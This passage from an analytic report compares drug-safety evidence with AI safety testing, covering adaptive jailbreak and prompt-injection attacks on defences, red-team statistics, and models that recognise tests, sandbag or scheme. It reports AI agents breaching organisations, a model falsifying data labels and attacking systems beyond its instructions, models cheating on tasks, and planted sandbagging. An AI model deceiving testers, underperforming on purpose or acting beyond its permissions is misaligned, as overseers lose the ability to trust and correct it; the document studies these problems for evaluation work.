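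Beliefs about mechanism can also lead researchers to discard evidence. In a large trial of pioglitazone, 14 people taking the drug and six in the comparison group had bladder tumours. The investigators judged that 11 of the 20 tumours had appeared too early for the drug to have caused them. Singh and Loke object that a drug might speed up a cancer within a year, and note that animal studies had already linked pioglitazone to bladder cancer. They keep the early cases, drop one benign tumour from the comparison group, and find that people taking the drug had 2.83 times the risk (95% interval 1.02 to 7.85). They call this conclusive, which is too strong, because with the benign tumour left in, the ratio is about 2.4 and the interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 6.1. The difference was still a good reason to investigate, especially alongside the animal results, and later observational studies supported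 the link.

### The case for trials

Defenders of trials have good reason to worry about false alarms. Loke, Price and Herxheimer note in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) that some spontaneous reports are inevitably spurious, and that researchers have followed up few of the case reports published in medical journals. Larger observational studies can also be badly wrong. According to Qureshi and colleagues, observational studies of hormone therapy after menopause found no harm to the heart, but large trials then found more cardiovascular events among treated women.

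Trials can measure even quite rare harms if they are large enough. In trials of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, a few infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. The increase was not statistically significant, but because of it officials knew to watch for the condition. They suspended vaccination within a year of the vaccine's introduction, after 15 reports, and a case-control study then found an increased risk, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

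Before two newer rotavirus vaccines went on sale, their makers ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* puts the risk of intussusception from RotaShield, an earlier vaccine, at between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000. Trials of that size should have detected a similar risk, and they found no increase. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later studies in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, we would expect less than one extra case among the roughly 30,000 vaccinated infants in each trial. The trials were large enough to test whether the new vaccines were as risky as RotaShield, which was the most important question, but detecting the smaller risk required surveillance after the vaccines went on sale.

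The broadest comparison of harm estimates from trials and observational studies is Golder and colleagues' 2011 study, which covers 58 analyses of particular harms. They divided the odds ratio from trials by the odds ratio from observational studies, so a result of 1 means the two were equal. The average was 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.15. Neither design consistently gave higher estimates of harm, which counts against dismissing observational evidence because it ranks below trials.

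But this result is an average, and the ratios behind it varied more than chance would explain. In 21 of the 58 comparisons, the two designs disagreed on statistical significance, though small numbers of cases may account for many of these disagreements. In one comparison, trials found that hormone therapy increased breast cancer, while observational studies found a decrease. Golder and colleagues report that this difference disappeared once researchers accounted for how soon after menopause women began treatment. The 58 comparisons also cover only harms that researchers had measured in both ways, so they provide no evidence about harms that trials missed entirely.

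Golder, Loke and Bland (2013), in *Comparison of Pooled Risk Estimates for Adverse Effects*, found that case-control studies gave slightly higher estimates of harm than other observational studies, although differences in dose or patients might explain the gap.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers can use re-challenge more easily than doctors. To confirm that a model is capable of a reported failure, testers can repeat the request thousands of times in a controlled setting without hurting anyone.

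Reports from use can also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Like case reports, these disclosures are strong evidence that such failures can happen, but only weak evidence of how often.

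To estimate how often a model fails, developers need to know how much it is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count the conversations or tasks, so it is better placed than a regulator who receives reports about a drug. The company could also search its records for failures without waiting for someone to complain. The FDA does something similar through Sentinel, which monitors health records and insurance claims. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate if companies publish incidents without usage totals, and they can't tell how many incidents went unreported.

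Medicine also treats approval as provisional. Natalizumab's makers suspended it after three cases, and an AI developer should likewise be ready to withdraw a safety claim when a failure contradicts it. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* cites a precautionary principle under which the party responsible for a hazardous activity bears the burden of proof. But drug withdrawals have been slow. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first report of a harm and the first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Even three years is too slow for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

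### Where drugs are a poor guide

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, but a drug doesn't, so finding no harms before release is better evidence of safety for a drug than for a model.

Drug safety also depends on nobody deliberately giving a drug to the patients it will harm. Once researchers learned that patients with antibodies to the JC virus had a higher risk of PML, doctors could steer them towards other treatments, whereas attackers who learn which request makes a model fail will send it. Misuse also undermines Vandenbroucke's argument for trusting observational studies of harm, which applies to effects that nobody intends or can predict. People who misuse a model intend the harm, and may choose the model because it makes the harm easier.

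Finally, surveillance can limit harm only after some has occurred. PML did terrible harm to three patients, but identifying their cases allowed the manufacturer to stop treating others while researchers investigated. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the virus could spread beyond control before the first report arrived, and withdrawing the model would not contain it.

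## Testing against attackers who adapt

When developers introduce a defence for an AI model, attackers study it and change their attacks to exploit what it misses. An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried as well as on the model, so a low rate against last year's attacks is weak evidence about how well the model will resist next year's.

### The average attack and the best one

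Suppose a developer tries 100 known jailbreaks on a model. Its safeguards always stop 99 of them and never stop the other one, so the attack success rate is 1%. An attacker with the same list needs at most 100 tries to find the jailbreak that works, and can then use it as often as she likes.

The success rate is an average over the attacks in the test, while a worst-case claim puts an upper limit on the success of any attack within the budget. If the most successful attack in the test is within the budget, the maximum is at least as high as that attack's success rate, but the test puts no upper limit on it.

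Medical researchers deal with untested cases by sampling. If the patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug later, the average effect should be similar in both groups. But attackers write jailbreaks to get past the safeguards in place at the time, and they will write new ones after seeing what developers have changed. Past and future attacks therefore come from different distributions, partly because of the defence itself.

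AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the company Gray Swan ran a large exercise with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, yet every model failed, which shows how far the mean can be from the maximum. The success rate also depends on the participants' habits. With the same models, it would have been higher if participants had kept repeating attacks that worked, and lower if they had moved on after each success.

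### Twelve published defences

Security engineers try not to rely on an attacker's ignorance, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot about a system by experimenting with it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military ciphers in 1883, they assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks only secrets that are easy to change, such as keys.

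Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences by this standard. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Static tests use a fixed list of attacks or attacks designed without the defence in mind. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in such tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

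| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | above 80% for one, 95% for the other |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against one in the second. Automated attacks beat one of the defences with hidden checks 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design, and 76% of the time when the design was kept completely secret.

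Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset of those scenarios. A success by any one participant counted for the whole group. This is the right way to count for a worst-case claim, which has to hold against the best attacker, but it doesn't show how well a typical attacker would do.

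The success rates don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks and chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. Neither choice weakens the main finding. Defences that were easy to break had passed their static tests, so passing such a test is little evidence of strength, since a weak defence is almost as likely to pass as a strong one.

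Static tests are still useful. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and many people who misuse a model will only copy a jailbreak they found online. A recent collection of public jailbreaks may be a reasonable sample for testing a claim about those people.

### Tests on agents in 2026

Later tests on agents found the same problem, though their headline averages need careful interpretation. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 mock web pages with harmless-looking pop-ups that led to a malicious download or a fake login or permission page. Their adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could try up to ten versions of a page. These attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

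Adaptation accounts for little of that figure. Agents with no defence fell for the original, fixed pages in 89% to 92% of runs, and most of the defences hardly reduced this. But SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots for signs of an attack, cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to 15.9% for agents that see both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptive attacks raised the rate to 80.6%.

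Zhang and colleagues then trained a different detector on their attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. A detector that blocked everything would also reduce the attack success rate to zero, so that rate means little without the false alarm rate. The test also used only fixed pages, so it doesn't show how well the detector would stop attackers who adapt to it.

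He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, recorded the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one model, this rate averaged 21.7% across the defences in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. But the static tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests covered only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

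Their own defence did much better. It trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task, instead of looking for text that resembles an attack. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. This is some evidence that defences can survive adaptation. However, all six attacks were automated, and in Nasr and colleagues' competition, people succeeded where automated search had failed.

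### When success rates can be compared

Even two adaptive tests may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and estimate them accurately. They found red-teaming studies that make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

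Huang and colleagues examined one study in which the reported success rate was 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got 392 answers to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the established attack got only one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by sending 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Llama 2 that was among the safest models in an earlier comparison. They drew 50 answers per request at a high randomness setting, and 83% of requests got at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

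Chouldechova and colleagues also found a real case in which the average success rate stayed the same while the risk from repeated tries rose. As they made Llama 2's answers more random, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But more requests went from having almost no chance of a harmful answer to having a small chance, so the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries increased.

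Scoring can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate. If a judge catches a share c of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share w of safe ones, the expected measured rate is

cα + w(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured success rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

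The requests may be a poor test. The 160 requests in the earlier comparison were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Developers can make results easier to compare by reporting the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. Samadi (2026) notes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that Anthropic's prompt injection tables include both. None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

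### How much a failed attack is worth

When a red team fails to break a model, the value of that result depends on how often the team would have succeeded against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptable one. Kaur calls these probabilities q₁ and q₀. After n independent failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The table shows the value of one failed campaign for someone who began with even odds. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

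| Breaks an unsafe model | Breaks an acceptable model | Value of one failure | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

All three teams have the same high success rate against unsafe models. But the third team succeeds equally often against acceptable models, so its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is acceptable. This could happen if the team counts trivial errors by the model as breaks.

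One failure by a team like the first divides the odds by 9. This is about as strong as the evidence that 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. Two independent failures divide the odds by 81, and three divide them by 729.

To estimate q₁, testers need to run the same campaign against a positive control, a model they know is unsafe, and record how often they break it. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. A few runs give only a rough estimate. If a team breaks the control in nine of ten campaigns, the 95% interval for q₁ is about 56% to 99.7%. If q₁ is at the lower end and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about two instead of nine.

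The control's fault must also be about as hard to find as the one that worries the testers. If it is easier to find, the estimate of q₁ will be too high. The estimate will also be too high if the real model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because testers would need a model they know is acceptable. Kaur's cautious solution is to use the highest plausible q₀, which gives the lowest value for a failed campaign.

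Testers must count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, counting them as 100 trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317, which amounts to near-certainty based on one person's failure to find an attack. For a second trial, a different tester should start again without the first one's notes. Two testers with the same training may still overlook the same attack, so their failures are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

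### Attack budgets and the effort to first break

A natural objection to adaptive testing is that a test allowing an attacker unlimited time and money would fail every model, good or bad, because such an attacker will eventually find a way through. Nasr and colleagues are open to this objection because they assume an attacker with large computing resources and say their aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

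Cryptographers can make a similar assumption because breaking a good cipher takes more computing power than anyone has. Safeguards on language models have no comparable margin. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If a team always succeeds, q₁ and q₀ are both 100%, and breaking another model provides no evidence about how good that model is. But the team can still measure how much effort the break took.

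*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Xander Davies leads the AISI red team that looks for these jailbreaks, which he describes as recipes for consistently getting accurate, harmful help, unlike a trick that produces one toxic remark. AISI's report similarly describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time also varies by type of harm, with five hours needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for those against other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

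Measuring how long attackers work makes their failures informative again, even if every model breaks in the end. Suppose a team has the same chance of breaking a model in each minute of work. If breaking it takes 10 minutes on average, the team has a 0.25% chance of failing for a full hour. If it takes 7 hours on average, the chance is 87%. An hour of failure is therefore about 350 times as likely with the stronger model.

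But a single first-break time is a rough measure. Under the same assumption, one break after 7 hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 277 hours (the 95% interval), so evaluators should use several teams. A safety claim also needs to give the number of attackers, not only the hours each one spends. If 20 independent teams attack a model that takes each of them 7 hours on average, the first break will come after an average of 21 minutes.

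Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. It called an attack universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Its July press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of finding the first universal attack.

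| Model | Cost of first universal jailbreak | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, above $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, above $14,200 | 0 |

These figures are a good answer to the objection, because some models passed and others failed under the same budget. The result also depends on how the search is done. On Grok, random combinations produced only 63 of the 448 universal jailbreaks, and combinations chosen with expert guidance produced the rest. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it used only known techniques. An attacker with a new technique might break the two stronger models for much less than $14,200. And an attacker who wants dangerous help from any capable model need only break the weakest, so a strong safeguard at one company may do little to reduce the overall risk.

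Developers could publish similar figures from their bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Readers would need to know how many people tried, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded, as well as the prize amounts.

A safety claim that states an attacker's budget should also state a date, because the same money buys more capable attackers each year. In December 2026, AISI reported on AI models that had attacked a hardened mock company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the attack easier. The models were also attacking a computer network rather than another model's safeguards. But if attackers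 can use models like these to search for jailbreaks, a claim that a model withstands $1,000 of effort could become false without any change to the model.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Critics of a safety claim need to state a budget too. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, so observation can't refute a claim that it is insecure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are insecure, because someone might guess the password tomorrow.

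Testing can't refute the claim that a sufficiently motivated attacker could get a model to help build a weapon. If a red team fails for a month, a critic can reply that it wasn't motivated enough. Herley uses almost the same phrase, "sufficiently motivated attacker", as an example of a condition too loosely defined to test. A claim that a skilled team will break the model within 40 hours can be tested, because it is wrong if the team fails. If the claim gives a probability, several teams will have to try.

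Herley worries mainly that security measures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. For example, users who followed the advice to have a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi. For AI, unnecessary safeguards could mean more refusals of harmless requests.

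*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. This describes red teaming well when a developer claims that its safeguards are sufficient, because each break refutes the claim and the developer must then fix the model or claim less. Counterexamples don't solve Herley's problem, because they can't show that a safeguard is useless.

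Comparing real-world outcomes with and without a safeguard won't easily show this either. Herley notes that if an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference. As a partial solution, he proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. To test an AI safeguard, a developer could randomly assign skilled red teams to attack the model with or without it and compare how long they take. This randomized trial would still estimate an average effect, but its participants would be the attackers the claim is about. If the safeguard made no difference to teams with the stated budget, the developer would have a reason to remove it.

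## Testing models that may recognise the test

Red teams look for ways that outsiders can make a model fail. A scheming model would misbehave without an outsider's help, and it could avoid getting caught by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is checking. Trials and benchmarks assume that a subject's behaviour under study predicts its behaviour outside the study. That assumption fails for a scheming model, however large the study is.

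### Watching people and watching models

People also change their behaviour when they know researchers are watching. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers' output reportedly rose in the 1920s because of the attention they were getting, though later analysts have disputed that account. A randomized trial can tolerate some of this because the researchers watch both the treatment group and the comparison group. If attention makes patients take their pills more regularly, it does so in both groups, and most of the effect disappears when the researchers subtract one mean from the other.

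Blinding solves a related problem. When patients don't know whether they are taking a drug or a dummy pill, both groups have the same expectations, so expectations can't explain a difference between the groups.

Control groups and blinding don't help much against scheming. The claim that a model is not scheming is about what that model does when nobody is checking, so there is no second group to compare it with. Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem if one of them recognises tests more often. Blinding hides which treatment a patient is getting but not the trial itself, whereas AI testers would have to hide the fact that there is a test. The error could also be larger, because a watched patient may behave somewhat better than usual, but a scheming model could suppress all of the behaviour that testers are looking for.

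### Why more tests may not help

Suppose a scheming model recognises the whole test programme with probability g and then behaves well throughout. Otherwise, each test independently exposes it with probability q. The model passes n tests with probability

g + (1 − g)(1 − q)^n

If a sound model always passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is

1 / [g + (1 − g)(1 − q)^n]

As n grows, (1 − q)^n shrinks towards zero, so the ratio rises towards 1/g. With g = 0.5, the ratio stays below 2 however many tests the model passes. Someone who initially gave scheming a 10% chance could not lower that estimate below about 5.3% on this evidence.

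The result is very different if the model recognises each test separately, again with probability g. It then passes a single test with probability 1 − (1 − g)q, and the likelihood ratio after n passes is

1 / [1 − (1 − g)q]^n

Recognition makes each test less informative, but the evidence from repeated tests still accumulates without an upper limit. The table shows the likelihood ratio when an unrecognised test has a 10% chance of exposing the model.

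| Tests passed | Recognises all or none, g = 0.5 | Recognises all or none, g = 0.1 | Recognises each separately, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 9.6 | 13 |
| 100 | just under 2 | just under 10 | 169 |

Even a model that recognises 95% of tests, each independently, would leave testers with a ratio of about 150 after 1,000 passes.

Real test programmes probably lie somewhere in between. Tests from one team often share software, simulated tools and a style of writing, so a model that notices a giveaway in one may notice it in all of them. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, all the tests together can't provide more information than that one strategy carries. The chance that a scheming model recognises every test limits the strength of the evidence. Ten tests from teams that share nothing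 may therefore provide stronger evidence than a thousand from one team.

A cautious schemer could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well unless it was sure that nobody was testing it. This would put g close to 1. Such a model would also behave well in most real use, so its average record might be excellent. It would misbehave only in situations that convinced it the opportunity was real, and a worst-case claim has to cover those situations.

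A perfect record can be a bad sign, because sound models make mistakes too. Suppose a sound model fails 1 test in 1,000 by accident, while a scheming model that has recognised the programme never fails. With g = 0.5, the schemer is then more likely than the sound model to produce a clean run of more than about 700 tests. In such a case, Navaie would be right that a pass can be evidence of deception. But this requires the schemer to avoid ordinary mistakes as well. If it made them at the usual rate, its record would look no different from a sound model's.

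The 1/g limit applies only to tests the model passes. A single test in which a model clearly pursues a hidden aim can refute the claim that it isn't scheming, however many other tests it recognised.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied covert behaviour in models before and after training meant to reduce it. Any drop in covert behaviour could mean that the training had worked, or that the models had become better at recognising the tests.

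The same ambiguity affects Apollo's results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo had three days to test the model in six scenarios. In one, a simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task, often mentioned being evaluated. At the lower of two reasoning settings, it did so in 41.1% of samples across the tests, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It couldn't see Sol's chain of thought, so it couldn't check whether awareness of being tested explained the difference between Astra and Sol.

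Earlier in 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) calls this case notable.

A model that seldom mentions tests may still be able to recognise them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model never sabotaged the research unprompted, and it mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. But when AISI showed it pairs of records, one from a real deployment and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Choosing between two records on request is easier than noticing a test unprompted, so 95% probably overstates how often the model would recognise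 a test by itself, but the result does show that the model's failure to mention tests more often was not due to a lack of ability.

Counting remarks also misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic gave a model an expense-auditing task whose prompt mentioned no grader, and used an interpretability tool to translate the model's internal activity into text. The text included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", but the model's visible reasoning contained nothing similar. In six models with public weights, Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between internal signs of awareness and what the models wrote (at most 0.19 in either direction). They checked their internal measure by comparing ordinary conversations with benchmark questions, so it may partly reflect subject matter.

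Models' awareness of being tested also seems to be growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by LessWrong forum contributor cheema (2026), cites figures Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during behavioural audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5.

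These percentages are rates per conversation, in models that nobody has shown to be scheming, whereas g is the chance that a scheming model recognises a whole programme. They are therefore not estimates of g, but they do make it unreasonable to assume that g is small.

### Looking for planted sandbagging

A scheming model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise led by AISI that tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, their scores had to rise by at least ten percentage points to show that they had the ability. The other three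 were not trained to sandbag, but the red team could add odd habits, such as switching languages, to any of the five versions to mislead the investigators.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three sound models, so a flag from this team was no evidence of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model.

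Further training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Correct answers from other tests didn't have this effect. The training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. But a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs only the higher score.

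Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without being trained to. But the planted sandbaggers may also have been harder to catch than real ones, because the red team trained them to underperform without reasoning about it, while a real sandbagger might write down its plan. The exercise can't provide a detection rate because it involved only ten models, counting an easier trial round, and one blue team.

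The result does affect how much weight to give other searches for sandbagging. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities in Opus 5, and a grading model marked 18 as possibly suspicious. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to gain points from the scoring system but decided that using it would be cheating. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have changed the results. This is some evidence against sandbagging that a model plans in writing, but weak evidence against sandbagging that it does not write about, because reading transcripts failed against the planted sandbaggers. The evidence would be stronger if the same procedure had first caught sandbaggers in a positive control.

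OpenAI is more open about this weakness. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### The sceptical view

A scheming model would behave better in a test than in real use, but contrived tests can also make models look worse than they are. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

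Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models often misunderstood what the test was for. The reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses, depending on the model. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack and ignored it. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and only six models were studied. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat every failure in a staged scenario as a sign of scheming.

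AISI's tests of Astra are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In simulations of difficult security challenges, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But a model can do damage without any hidden aim if it mistakes the real world for a test, and AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

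Sceptics also point out that a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly linked in open models, though it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate of awareness isn't a reliable guide. These are sound objections to reading Apollo's 41.1% as the share of Astra's good behaviour that is fake, but they don't make a pass stronger evidence against scheming. Researchers found the weak link in models that nobody has reason to think are scheming, whereas a scheming model does behave differently when it recognises a test.

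### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each continue from there. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. To check the realism, OpenAI asked a model to tell Astra's simulated runs from the original records. The model mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

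Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so awareness might have explained Astra's better record. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, slightly more than the 53% reduction overall. This is good evidence that the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness they didn't express.

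Neither model received a flag of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor catches every case, the rule of three would put the rate of such actions for Astra below about 1 in 18,000 on tasks like these. But ordinary coding tasks seldom offer a scheming model anything worth the risk of exposure, and scenarios that would tempt it more are less like everyday work. AISI writes that its sabotage scenarios necessarily involve higher stakes than the deployment records it compares them with, and that this probably helps models tell the two apart.

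According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a scenario that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also warns that even simulations built from real conversations can contain inconsistent tool responses that reveal that they are simulations.

Making tests more realistic lowers g in the formula. Reducing g from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the limit on the likelihood ratio from 2 to 10. Nobody knows how far any method has lowered g, because measuring it requires a scheming model. Testers could train a model to misbehave only when it believes it is unobserved and see how often it recognises their tests, but that model might recognise them more or less often than one that began scheming by itself.

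### Comparing behaviour with and without awareness

Testers can also deliberately vary a model's awareness that it is being tested. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which models often cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the design is better than comparing runs in which a model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't, because those runs may differ in other ways.

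The cheating rate without the added line may still be too low as an estimate for real use. Let u be the rate when the model is unaware of the test, v the rate when it is aware, and a the share of runs in which it works out for itself that it is in a test. The measured rate without the line is then

av + (1 − a)u

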